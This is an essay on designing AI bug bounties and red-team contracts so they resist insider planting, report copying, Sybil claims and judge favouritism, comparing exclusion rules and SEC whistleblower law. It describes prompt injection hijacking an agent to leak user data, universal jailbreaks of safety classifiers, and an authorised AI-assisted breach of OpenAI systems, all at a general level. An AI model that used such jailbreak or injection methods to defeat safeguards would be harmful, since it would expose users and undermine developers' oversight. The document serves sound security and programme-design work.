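# Designing bounty and red-team payments that resist collusion and self-dealing

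## What bounties and red-team contracts pay for, and how they are cheated

A bug bounty is a payment that an organisation promises to whoever first reports a qualifying flaw in its software. Companies have offered bounties since the 1990s to get strangers to look for security holes, and AI developers now also offer them for ways of making a model do what its makers tried to prevent. The same companies hire red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and some software projects offer prize money in timed contests. In every case the payer wants to hear about flaws from people who had no hand in them. But an engineer can report a bug he wrote himself, through a friend, and someone who sorts incoming reports can submit a copy of one. These reports look much like an honest finder's, which makes it hard to design a scheme that pays only the honest finder.

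### Bounties, contests and contracts

In an open bounty, the developer (the organisation whose system is under test) publishes what it will pay for and roughly how much, and the offer stays open for months or years. A finder who searches for three months and finds nothing earns nothing. Usually only the first report of a flaw earns money. Salesforce, for example, pays nothing for a flaw that another researcher has already reported or that its own staff found earlier.

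An audit contest runs for a fixed period and pays from a fixed prize pool. On Code4rena, a contest platform for blockchain software, a project funds the pool and opens its code, and anyone who has registered can compete during a submission phase. Code4rena's *How it works* distinguishes validators, who review and organise the submissions, from judges, who decide whether a finding is valid and how severe it is. Zellic, the security firm behind the platform, describes a pool with 96% for high- and medium-severity flaws and 4% for the three best reports on minor matters. The judge, an independent auditor who may face thousands of submissions, receives a separate fee. Several finders of the same flaw can share in the pool under a formula, so any money a cheat takes reduces the other finders' shares.

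A red-team contract pays testers to spend a set number of days on an agreed target, for a fee that normally doesn't depend on how many flaws they find. In November 2026 OpenAI announced such an engagement with Cathedral, an outside security firm. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use its models to attack its defences. Working with the staff lets testers reach weaknesses that an outsider could not, but it also gives them inside knowledge, which matters if they later file a bounty claim.

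### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI runs several schemes, including a Safety Bug Bounty that it opened to the public on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026). This bounty takes reports of abuse and safety problems that would not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text, for instance on a web page, hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's data or do something harmful. To qualify, the hijack must work at least half the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that finders may use only their own test accounts as victims and that the problem must have a clear remedy. A news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, gives the top reward as $7,500. OpenAI's own bounty teams triage the reports, first sorting them into valid, invalid and already known.

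Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards, fall outside that programme, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biological safety questions. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Finders apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

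The largest recent change is to OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty, which covers conventional vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the highest figure is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, the reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577. This nearly eightfold increase strengthens the incentive to manufacture a finding as much as the incentive to look for a real one.

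Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models. Anthropic runs the programme through HackerOne, a company that handles bounty reports for many developers. Accepted finders sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of the model. A jailbreak counts if it extracts detailed answers to those questions. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade the answers on a sliding scale, at its "sole criteria and discretion".

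Anthropic later opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills in its Claude Fable 5 model, and published a draft severity scale. The scale adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Finders paid according to this scale would gain from leaking their techniques, because the last score is zero for a technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential and the maximum for a public one.

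### From discovery to payment

A hypothetical AI developer has a bounty pool of $1,000,000 a year. It pays $30,000 for each top-grade finding, such as a new universal jailbreak, and less for lesser ones, making about 40 awards a year in total. The top price is in line with what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Each top-grade award takes 3% of the pool, so 33 of them would use up nearly all of it.

When a finder working alone gets a jailbreak to work, nobody else knows the method at first, unless she used a test account supplied by the developer, whose staff may be able to see her attempts. This is plausible because Anthropic lists testing its own monitoring as one aim of its programme.

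The finder files her report through a platform. HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, by one of its analysts, explains that every report to a programme the company manages goes first to its triage team, which removes duplicates and reports that do not qualify. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* describes the same arrangement on a rival platform, where triagers try to reproduce the flaw and check that it is in scope. So the first people to read the jailbreak often work for neither the finder nor the developer.

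The report then goes to the developer. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a page of the software company's public handbook, shows how many people may see it there. A security engineer on rotation picks it up and usually trusts the platform's validation without repeating it. The engineer copies the report into GitLab's internal tracker, alerts the product manager and the engineering manager responsible for the feature, and adds a note for a "bug bounty council" with a suggested reward. A colleague checks the severity score, which determines who must approve the award. In the invented scheme, one person, the judge, decides whether a report qualifies and at what grade.

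The finder sees little of this. She gets messages and status changes, but HackerOne hides the name of the person handling her report. She also cannot search the queue to check whether the earlier report she supposedly duplicated exists. GitLab, however, sends the finder of a duplicate a link to the existing entry and makes that entry public 90 days after releasing the fix, so she can check then.

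HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* allows two to four business days for triage, another four to ten days for the developer's review, and about two weeks from submission to payment. HackerOne labels these times as placeholders, and elsewhere in the guide it puts payment after the fix. GitLab may pay part of an award at triage and the rest after 30 days, even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. Prompt payment is good for finders, but it also means a program can pay the full award before anyone has asked how the flaw got there.

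### What counts as independent

An independent finding meets three conditions. The finder did not create the flaw or deliberately leave it in place. The finder did not learn of it from a privileged source, such as internal test results, the report queue or an employee who leaked it. The finder has no hidden tie to the developer, the payer (whoever funds the reward, often the developer itself) or the judge.

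Knowledge is privileged only if other finders lack it. Anthropic gives its question list to every finder it accepts, so knowing the questions gives none of them an advantage over the others, but having a copy of the internal rubric would. It also matters whether a finder's ties are hidden, because a payer must know that a finder once worked for the developer before it can decide whether to accept the claim despite that tie.

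### Seven ways to cheat

The sums below come from the invented scheme.

1. *Planting a flaw.* An engineer at the developer loosens a filter so that one odd phrasing slips past it, and a friend reports the phrasing as a universal jailbreak. They split $30,000. The developer has paid for damage its own employee did, and until it repairs the filter anyone else who hits on the phrasing can use it.

2. *Tipping off an outsider.* A member of the safety team notices a real weakness during an internal test and describes it to a former colleague instead of logging it. The colleague files a report two days later and collects $30,000. The developer buys what it already had. Users lose as well, because the employee has a reason to keep the flaw out of the developer's records: once it is there, the outside report is a duplicate and worth nothing.

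3. *Copying from the report queue.* A triager closes a stranger's valid report as unimportant and passes the method to an accomplice. The accomplice files a reworded version, which a second triager accepts at $30,000. The original finder bears the loss. The developer pays once for a real flaw, as it would have done anyway, and may never notice. This is not hypothetical: in 2022 HackerOne caught an employee copying finders' reports for money.

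4. *Collecting twice for contracted work.* A red-team contractor finds a jailbreak in the second week of her contract and leaves it out of her report. A month later her brother submits it to the bounty for $30,000. The developer pays twice for the same hours, and in the meantime it may have released a model on the strength of a report that omitted the worst flaw.

5. *Using several accounts.* A finder has one jailbreak that survives small changes of wording. He files three versions from three accounts, as three discoveries, and asks for $90,000. This is a Sybil attack, one person posing as several, and he may have found the jailbreak quite honestly; what he fakes is the number of findings. The developer overpays by $60,000, and less is left in the pool for everyone else.

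6. *A judge favouring a finder.* Suppose the scheme borrows OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work half the time, and a finder has one that works four times in ten. The judge, a friend of his, runs three batches of ten attempts, keeps the best batch and approves the award. A single batch would show five or more successes about 37% of the time; at least one of three will do so about 75% of the time. The judge need not falsify a single result. The money comes out of the pool, and honest finders whose attacks got only one batch lose by comparison.

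7. *A developer arranging results that count in its favour.* Before a launch the developer pays friendly testers for a handful of easily fixed flaws and closes an outsider's universal jailbreak as out of scope. It then tells customers that a year of paid attacks turned up nothing serious. Here the developer gains, and the losers are the people who rely on its account: customers, insurers, regulators and the outsider who went unpaid. A developer that is both payer and judge has little reason to look for this kind of cheating.

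A rule that is fair to honest finders can still pay a cheat. When a new report makes GitLab realise that it wrongly closed an earlier one, it reopens the earlier report and also rewards the new finder. It pays the new finder $100 for a low-severity flaw or, for a more serious one, a sum equal to the initial payment at triage. Under this rule, the accomplice in the third example would get part of the money he wanted.

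### Why a valid report does not settle the matter

HackerOne's conditions for a reward are that the flaw is in scope, reproducible and previously unknown, and that the finder has followed the rules and kept the matter confidential. Triagers can check most of these conditions by running the attack and searching the records, but they can't learn from them where the finder's knowledge came from. The "previously unknown" condition is the most relevant to that question. In practice, though, it means only that the flaw is absent from the developer's records, and a tipster can keep it out of them by writing nothing down.

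A planted flaw may even earn more than a genuine one, since whoever planted it knows exactly when it occurs and can write perfect instructions for reproducing it. OpenAI now pays a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration, according to Clubic. The bonus is sensible because a good demonstration helps engineers fix the flaw, but an insider would find it easier to earn than an outsider would.

Honest reports can also look like cheating. Two nearly identical submissions a day apart may be copied, but finders increasingly search with AI tools, and similar tools can lead different people to the same vulnerability. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI is making such rediscovery more likely, and that Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines for 2027. A reviewer who treated every match as theft would deny payment to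 people who had earned it.

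## Who may be paid: exclusion rules for staff, contractors and relatives

A valid report doesn't show where the finder's knowledge came from, so many payers start with the cruder defence of refusing to pay certain people at all. Choosing whom to exclude is difficult because a short list misses most of the people who could cheat, but lengthening it turns away honest finders, including some who know the system best.

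### What existing rules say

Under its bounty terms, last updated on 20 November 2026, Microsoft does not pay current employees, their parents, siblings, spouses or children, or anyone in their household. Former employees must wait six months. External staff, such as agency temps and vendors' employees, can't claim while their work requires access to Microsoft's corporate network, or for six months after that work ends.

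The exact wording of Microsoft's terms leaves gaps. The family rule applies only to relatives of current employees, so a contractor's sister may claim, and so may the wife of an engineer who left last week. The six months are counted back from the day of submission, regardless of when the finder learned of the flaw, so an engineer who notices a weakness on his last day can keep quiet for half a year and then file. He would still break another term, under which every finder warrants that the submission is his own work and uses nobody else's information, but Microsoft would need some way to detect the breach.

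Microsoft also contradicts itself about flaws it already knows. Its eligibility criteria require a flaw to be unknown to Microsoft, but its FAQ promises a reward for the first outside report of a known flaw that hasn't been fixed. If staff follow the FAQ, an employee can log a flaw properly and then tip off a friend, who can still collect the reward. The exclusion list then has to prevent a payment that a duplicate check would otherwise have blocked.

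A blockchain foundation that offers up to $1,000,000 for a critical flaw has a gentler rule. Its employees, contractors and grantees, and the teams that write the software in scope, may report flaws and earn points on a public leaderboard, but they get no money. The rule has no waiting period for people who leave and no provision for relatives. However, it also denies payment to some people who find flaws in software they did not help write. The scope includes ten rival programs that run the network, and a programmer on one of them who finds a flaw in another gets only points.

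Code4rena, the contest platform, requires finders to disclose "any conflicts of interest or unfair advantages" and then either withdraw or give up their award. Its code of conduct names no excluded groups and doesn't define a conflict, so finders have to decide for themselves whether they have one.

OpenAI's page for its Security Bug Bounty, in the version that offered $200 to $6,500 per flaw, lists no exclusions for staff, contractors or relatives. However, the programme adopts the standard disclosure terms of Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts it, so staff may still be ineligible. Immunefi's *Rules*, which apply across its large platform for blockchain bounties, contain no staff exclusion either, but each project adds its own rules. An employee or relative may therefore have to read a programme page, a platform's terms and an employment contract to learn whether they can claim. Putting the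 whole answer on the programme page would be better.

### Status or access

The payer can exclude claimants based on who they are, such as employees, contractors or spouses (a status test), or based on what they could have seen, such as the code, the filter settings, the unreleased question set or other finders' reports (an access test).

Employment status is easy to check, because someone can compare a name with the payroll in a minute, and finders know whether they are eligible before they start work. But it is a poor guide to who has inside knowledge. A cook in the company canteen is an employee, while an outside consultant who can open every internal test result may not be.

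Microsoft applies a status test to employees and an access test to external staff. The access test is coarse because it is based on access to the corporate network. A contractor may need that network only to book meeting rooms, while a triager at an outside platform can read every incoming report without logging in to the developer's network.

An access test needs better records, because the developer has to know who could open which files. The test has to be based on what a person could have seen, since nobody can prove what they actually read. Even good logs don't record what people hear in informal conversation. This is a serious weakness when the test is applied to employees, who share chat channels and meetings with the people who build the safeguards. It matters much less for outsiders, whose access usually comes through an account that someone had to open for them.

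So it is probably sensible to apply a status test to current employees and an access test to everyone else. Excluding employees from the public bounty does little harm if the developer rewards them separately, but excluding every outsider who has ever invoiced the developer does much more.

The access test should also apply separately to each part of the system. In the invented scheme, someone who has seen the biology filter's settings could not claim for a jailbreak of that filter, but could claim for a flaw in the billing system. Receiving material that every accepted finder gets, like the question list in Anthropic's programme, would not count as access.

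### How long a former insider should wait

A waiting period works because a former insider's knowledge becomes less useful as engineers fix flaws and replace filters, and as other finders report the same flaws first. The length of the wait should depend on how quickly this happens.

Suppose that half of the weaknesses an engineer knows about on leaving are gone after three months, and half of the remainder three months later. On average, a secret that would earn $30,000 today is then worth:

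$$\$30{,}000 \times 2^{-\text{wait}/\text{half-life}}$$

With a half-life of three months, a six-month wait cuts the value to $7,500 and a twelve-month wait cuts it to $1,875. With a half-life of a year, a six-month wait still leaves about $21,000, so it is a weak deterrent. A developer can estimate its own half-life from its bug tracker by counting how many of the flaws open on a given day were still open three, six and twelve months later. It should do this separately for model safeguards, since a weakness in how a model was trained may last much longer than a bug in a web page.

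Price rises make the wait a weaker deterrent. Someone who held back the one-click account takeover in OpenAI's illustration for six months, while its price rose to $51,577, would collect about $12,900 on average, even with the three-month half-life. That is twice the $6,500 available at the start. OpenAI protected people who had just filed honestly by applying the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and topping up rewards from the previous 30 days, Clubic reports.

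The waiting period before a former employee can be paid should start when their access ended, which may be well before their last day of employment. An engineer who lost access when she moved from the safeguards team to sales, eight months before leaving, would have only four months of a one-year wait left. If the developer replaces the filter she worked on, her wait for that filter can end immediately. With these limits, a one-year wait is tolerable because it excludes former employees only from the parts of the system they had access to.

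The exclusion should never expire for an engineer who reports a flaw in code he wrote or a setting he chose. Paying him would reward him for his own mistake, and the payer can't easily tell a mistake from a flaw planted on purpose. The developer's version history usually shows who wrote what.

### Relatives and friends

Microsoft's family rule would stop none of the go-betweens in the earlier examples of cheating. The engineer's friend is not family, and the rule doesn't cover relatives of contractors, such as the red-team contractor's brother. The safety-team member's former colleague would be ineligible only if he had left within the past six months.

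A household rule still makes sense. People who live together overhear each other's calls and often share money, so the employee gains directly from the reward. The rule affects few people, and a payer can partly check compliance by comparing addresses and bank details.

The case for excluding siblings and parents who live elsewhere is weaker. Employers don't keep lists of their employees' adult siblings, so a rule against them would mostly exclude people who disclose the relationship. A security researcher whose sister works in the developer's accounts department has probably learned nothing useful from her. Requiring him to declare the relationship seems enough.

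A broader rule can cover friends: nobody may claim a reward for a flaw that an ineligible person told them about, or pass part of a reward to such a person. Microsoft forbids finders to name someone else as the recipient, unless the finder is a minor. That prevents the most obvious way of diverting the money, but a finder could still transfer it to a friend later. The broader rule is hard to enforce, but it makes claiming on a tip-off from an ineligible person a clear breach, whoever makes the claim.

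### Contractors, grantees, investors and rivals

The access test decides eligibility for most contractors. It excludes a tester with an internal account but allows a caterer to claim. It also excludes triagers and platform staff if the clause mentions access to other people's reports.

The blockchain foundation's rule against paying grantees makes some sense where the grant pays someone to work on the software in scope. But if an AI developer that funded outside safety research copied the rule, it would stop paying many of the people best able to find jailbreaks. A grant alone doesn't give a researcher inside knowledge of the filters, so a grantee should declare the grant and remain eligible, unless it came with internal data.

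An investor with a few shares is in much the same position. An investor with a board seat may see test results before a launch, in which case the access test applies. Any large investor also gains when a paid test finds nothing serious, which is a reason to require a declaration from anyone testing a model on the developer's behalf, whatever they have seen.

There is little reason to exclude staff of rival developers, who have the right skills and no inside knowledge, and who may look harder for flaws than anyone else. Microsoft leaves the decision to their employers by making a finder ineligible if her organisation doesn't let her take part. For public-sector staff, it pays the reward to the organisation, after an ethics officer or similar official has signed a letter. A developer could use the same method with employees of security firms, so that the firm knows about the claim and can object.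 If several AI developers paid into one pool, their staff would have to declare that they work for one of the funders.

### Refuse payment, or ask for disclosure?

A fixed list of excluded people is quick to apply but sometimes unfair. Disclosure lets the payer consider each tie individually, but it depends on people reporting their ties, and Code4rena's version gives them little incentive to do so. A finder who did three weeks of unrelated work for the project two years ago must withdraw or lose the award if he discloses it as a conflict, but if he says nothing, he loses the award only if somebody finds out.

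For example, if the payer discovers one hidden tie in five and the only penalty is losing the $30,000 reward, hiding a tie is worth $24,000 on average. Disclosure is then the better choice only if the payer approves more than 80% of declared ties. If discovery also leads to a ban that costs the finder another $30,000 in future rewards, hiding a tie is worth $18,000 on average, and the payer needs to approve just over 60%. Code4rena can suspend or remove people, which helps, but more people would disclose their ties if honest disclosure usually led to payment.

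Disclosure also works better early, because a finder who asks about a tie before spending three months on a search has much less to lose from the answer than one who already has a working jailbreak. The payer should answer in writing, so that a later reviewer can't reverse the decision on the same facts.

### Hard cases

The table shows whether each of four claimants could be paid under three of the published rules, if an AI developer had adopted them, and under the part-by-part access test.

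| Claimant | Microsoft's rule | Points-only rule | Code4rena's rule | Access test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling contractor who never saw the safeguards | Yes, unless the work requires the corporate network | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Former engineer who finds a flaw in month seven | Yes, if it is his own work | Yes | No, if he had an unfair advantage | Only for parts he did not see or that have since changed |
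| Red-team firm's employee who reports privately | No, if her work requires the corporate network; otherwise only with her employer's consent | No, if "contractor" includes the firm's staff | No, if she has a conflict | No, for the system her firm tests |
| Outsider using the developer's own public model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim that the labeller "never saw the safeguards" needs checking. People who label data for an AI developer follow written instructions to sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If the developer uses the same instructions to train its filter or to grade jailbreaks, the labeller has in effect seen the rubric. If he only did unrelated work, such as labelling photographs of street signs, he should be paid.

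The former engineer's leaving date is not enough to decide whether he should be paid. If his old team built the filter after he left, his discovery of a flaw in it is probably new. If he helped to test the filter, he may be remembering the flaw. Microsoft's wording makes him eligible in month seven in both cases, provided he says the work is his own. A one-year wait covering only what he could see while employed would let him claim for the new filter during that year, but not for the old one. He should also say when and how he found the flaw, so that a reviewer can check his account.

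The red-team firm's employee is the hardest of the four cases. The developer has hired her firm to search a particular system, so any flaw she finds there during the contract belongs in the firm's report, even if she finds it on her day off. If she works on another project and can't open the firm's notes on this one, she has no more access than an outsider, but the developer can't verify this. The firm's written consent is useful here because the firm risks its contract if it approves someone who did have access.

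Using a public model gives an outsider no inside knowledge, because every finder can use it. Access to an unreleased model that only staff and selected partners can use should count as inside knowledge. Honest finders also face a risk when they use the developer's own model to work out an attack, because staff who see their attempts could fix the flaw and claim it was already known, or pass the flaw to a friend. The rules should say that nothing the developer learns by watching a finder use its tools counts as prior knowledge.

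### Findings made with AI tools

Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*, reported on 18 September that the security startup Hacktron, working under OpenAI's bounty programme, had used Anthropic's Claude to reach an internal OpenAI code repository. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, the researchers uploaded a specially built image to OpenAI's community forum, which runs on Discourse software, and took control of the forum's server. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on system then let them act as an OpenAI employee. They proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's private code as proof and stopped there.

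Claude wrote the attack code for the image. An older version, Opus 4.8, had failed at this, but the team succeeded with Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, a day before the break-in. India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that the operation took less than 72 hours. A human researcher directed the work and made the decisions, according to Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

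OpenAI paid the $6,500 even though a competitor's model, Claude, had done much of the technical work. India TV News explains that OpenAI paid only for the flaw in its own systems because Discourse was outside the scope of its bounty. OpenAI seems right to have paid for AI-assisted work, since Claude gave the researchers skill and speed but no private knowledge of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware notes that they used a version with some cyber restrictions relaxed for authorised researchers, so not every rival researcher had an equal tool. But that advantage came from Anthropic, which had no part in OpenAI's decision to pay.

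Other payers also accept AI-assisted reports, with conditions. Microsoft requires finders to verify and stand behind everything they submit, including anything an AI tool produced, and may suspend people who send large numbers of reports that no human has validated. Its requirement that a submission be the finder's "own work" therefore can't exclude all use of AI. Immunefi requires a report to be substantially the finder's own and rejects AI-generated reports that lack the required information about the flaw's impact. Payers set such conditions because bad reports take time to read. According to Clubic, the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, some of them made with AI.

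Hacktron has since become the kind of finder that exclusion rules are meant for. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement that it would work with the firm to 6 November. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes that the firm's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers, concentrate on connections with outside services, and get broader access to OpenAI's most advanced models.

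A strict status rule would now bar Hacktron's staff from every OpenAI bounty. An access test would bar them from claiming for the connections they test and anything else they can see, but leave other bounties open to them. Under either rule, a developer in this position should ask the firm to list, on the day the contract starts, the flaws it has found but not yet reported. Without that list, nobody can later tell whether the firm found a flaw before the contract or during it. Immunefi avoids some of these cases by forbidding projects to recruit its finders for commercial work or private bounties, but this also stops a developer from hiring people who have just shown they can break in.

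### The cost of excluding too many people

Suppose that former staff and contractors would file ten top-grade reports a year in the invented scheme, and that two of the ten would come from cheating. At $30,000 per report, the developer would pay $300,000 for eight independent findings, or $37,500 per finding. If half the reports came from cheating, each independent finding would cost $60,000. The cost per independent finding is the $30,000 payment divided by the honest share of reports. In the first case, a developer that would gladly pay $37,500 to learn of a universal jailbreak loses by excluding the whole group.

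This calculation understates the harm of open rules because the tainted share would rise above a fifth once people learned that nobody checks, and because a planted flaw does damage beyond the bounty paid for it. It also overstates the harm in one way, since a tip-off about a real weakness at least gets it fixed. Still, the calculation shows that excluding a group makes sense when much of what it reports is tainted, and that inside access predicts this better than a job title does.

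A developer should never reject a report because the person who sent it is ineligible for payment. A former contractor who can't claim a bounty may decide that writing up a flaw isn't worth her time, or she may publish it. Points or public credit cost the developer almost nothing and give her some reason to report the flaw to the developer.

### A model clause

A developer could adapt the following wording. The periods are starting points, to adjust once it has measured how long its own flaws last.

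1. Our current employees, and people who live with them, can't collect rewards from this programme. Employees should use our internal route.

2. You can't collect a reward for a flaw in any part of our system if you could see non-public material about that part during the past twelve months. This includes code, filter settings, unreleased questions, grading or labelling instructions, internal test results and other people's reports. It doesn't include material we give to every finder. If we replace the part sooner, your wait ends.

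3. You can't collect a reward for a flaw in something you wrote or configured, however long ago. You also can't collect one for a flaw you learned of from someone who could not claim it, or share a reward with such a person.

4. If you or your employer test a system for us under contract, report flaws in that system under the contract. If you work for a security firm and want to claim for anything else, send us the firm's written consent.

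5. Before we pay you, tell us about any other tie to us or to the people who judge reports, such as past work, a grant, an investment or a relative on our staff. You can ask us about a tie before you start. We will answer in writing within ten working days, and we will refuse payment only if the tie gave you non-public information or influence over our decision. If you hide a tie, you lose the reward.

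6. You may use any AI tool, including ours. Reproduce the flaw yourself before you report it, and tell us if you had special access to a model. We won't call a flaw "already known" because we saw you find it with our tools.

7. Anyone may report a flaw, and we will credit anyone who does, even if we can't pay them.

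## Paying insiders by a separate route

Employees who can't claim a bounty are often the first to know about a flaw. Suppose an engineer notices that an odd phrasing gets past her company's biology filter. She can log it, which means extra work and perhaps an argument with the team that built the filter. She can also keep quiet, or tip off a friend, who collects $30,000. Most engineers would probably log it, but under a flat ban on paying employees, logging it is the only option that leaves them worse off.

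American fraud law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. The people who know most about a fraud usually work where it happened, and some of them helped commit it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays informants under rules it adopted in 2011. The False Claims Act, debated in the Senate in 1863, lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered.

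### How the SEC decides which insiders to pay

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case if the sanctions exceed $1,000,000 (*§ 240.21F-3 Payment of awards*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations). The whistleblower must voluntarily provide original information that leads to successful enforcement.

The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* defines "original" information. It must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else, unless that person got it from her. Things she saw or heard at work count, so an ordinary employee can collect an award, whereas most bounties would exclude her. She must also report promptly. Corso (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to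 pay a man who had tipped off a journalist about possible foreign bribery but went to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way.

Some insiders can't normally claim for what they learned through their jobs:

- officers, directors, trustees and partners, if someone else told them of the misconduct or they learned of it through the company's own procedures for catching violations;
- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, and outside firms that do this work;
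- firms hired to investigate possible violations;
- public accountants, for most of what they learn about a client in an audit that securities law requires.

A director who sees the fraud himself can still claim an award, because the rule depends on how a person learned the information, much like the access test for bounties. It mostly excludes people whose job is to receive reports of wrongdoing or look for it. If they could be paid for taking what they find straight to the SEC, they would have less reason to get the company to act on it.

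Despite the exclusion, a compliance officer can claim an award if she reasonably believes that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. She can also claim one once 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor, the audit committee or the chief legal or compliance officer. If they evidently knew already, the 120 days run from when she found out.

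The SEC (2014) first paid an audit and compliance employee under these rules in August 2014. The employee had reported wrongdoing to a supervisor and others at the company, which did nothing for 120 days. The employee then took the same information to the SEC, which brought a case and paid the employee more than $300,000. Similar awards followed. *SEC Grants $2.4 Million Whistleblower Award to Compliance Official* (Schweller, 2024) describes one of about $2.5 million, made in April 2024 to a compliance official who had also waited 120 days. The law firm Mintz (2014) points out that the SEC has said companies shouldn't treat the 120 days as a "grace period" for deciding what to do.

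If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as having arrived on the date of her internal report, so she doesn't lose priority by going to her company first. Using the company's channels can also raise her award, while unreasonable delay or interfering with those channels can lower it, under the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*. By contrast, a developer that only runs a public bounty gives an employee nothing for logging a flaw.

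The SEC also bars people from claiming for information they got from an excluded person, unless the excluded person could have used it or the information concerns that person's own possible violations. For example, a compliance officer's brother can't collect on what she told him about her employer, but he might if she told him about a fraud of her own.

### When the informant helped to cause the wrong

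Under the False Claims Act, the person who sues normally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. If that person "planned and initiated" the fraud, the court may reduce the share by as much as it thinks appropriate, taking into account how far they advanced the case. If they are convicted of a crime arising from their role in the fraud, they get nothing and must leave the case, which the government can continue.

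A Massachusetts judge applied both provisions in February 2026. David Perry ran a sober home, a residence for people recovering from addiction. Bournewood, a mental health hospital, paid for some of its patients to live there and billed the government for their treatment. Perry sued in 2021, accusing Bournewood of paying kickbacks. His suit led to a $6.5 million settlement in 2024, and he asked for more than $1 million of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower's Crimes Bar $1 Million Fraud Settlement Share* (2026).

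By then Perry had pleaded guilty to 34 counts connected with the home. *When Fraud Involvement Disqualifies FCA Whistleblowers* (Mocho, Robey-Phillips and Christian, 2026) explains that he had conspired with patients to distribute drugs and had offered free housing in exchange for sex. None of the counts was for kickbacks or false claims. The judge still refused him any share for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. He had planned and initiated the fraud, and he couldn't have committed his other crimes without taking part in it.

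This was only the second decision on the conviction clause, so other courts may read the clause more narrowly. The first, in 2015, denied a share to a man convicted of conspiring to commit the fraud in question.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's programme, likewise rules out an award for anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. A participant without a conviction can still claim, but the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-16 Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct* requires the SEC to leave out of its calculation any sanctions that he pays himself, and any paid by an organisation whose liability rests substantially on conduct he directed, planned or initiated. Suppose one firm pays $4 million for a scheme that he planned, and another pays $6 million in the same case for a scheme of its own. His award would be 10% to 30% of the $6 million, or $600,000 to $1.8 million, and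 the SEC could choose a figure low in that range because of his part in the wrongdoing. The False Claims Act, by contrast, lets the court decide how much to reduce a planner's award.

### What carries over to a bounty

A developer can apply the principle behind these rules by paying insiders for disclosing problems that others hid, but not for problems they created themselves or were already paid to find. This works well for some employees and less well for others.

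An engineer who reports a flaw he created should get nothing, whether he planted it or made an honest mistake. This is stricter than the False Claims Act, which lets a court leave part of the share to someone who planned the fraud but was not convicted. It is closer to the SEC's rule. Both laws still pay some guilty informants because a fraud often involves several people and the participants have the evidence. But an engineer can loosen a filter alone, so there may be nobody else for him to expose, and paying him would encourage him to do it again. However, the developer should promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, or staff will hide their mistakes.

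The SEC's exception for tips about the source suggests that the developer could pay the engineer's friend for reporting the engineer instead of the flaw. Any go-between the engineer approached might then report him. The developer should not pay anyone who proposed the scheme. Otherwise, two friends could stage schemes and take turns collecting the reward for reporting them.

A member of the internal red team already earns a salary for finding jailbreaks. Suppose she reports one, her manager closes the report to protect a launch date, and she escalates it. The two halves of the principle then conflict, because she was paid to find the flaw but somebody else hid it. The 2014 award suggests that a reward for escalating is reasonable, since her salary covered finding the flaw but probably not a fight with her manager.

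The principle doesn't settle the case of an accountant at the developer who stumbles on a jailbreak while drafting a memo. She didn't create the flaw, finding it wasn't her job, and nobody hid it. Whistleblower laws deal with wrongdoing, and most flaws in AI systems are not wrongdoing. The funding also differs, since the SEC pays awards from a fund financed entirely by sanctions, while a developer pays its staff from its own budget. The argument for paying the accountant is that her report is useful and she had no duty to look for the flaw.

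### What a developer can offer its staff

Salary alone is the right way to pay people whose job is to find flaws, though they may leave a valuable finding out of the log. The developer can reduce this risk by having its test tools record every successful attack automatically.

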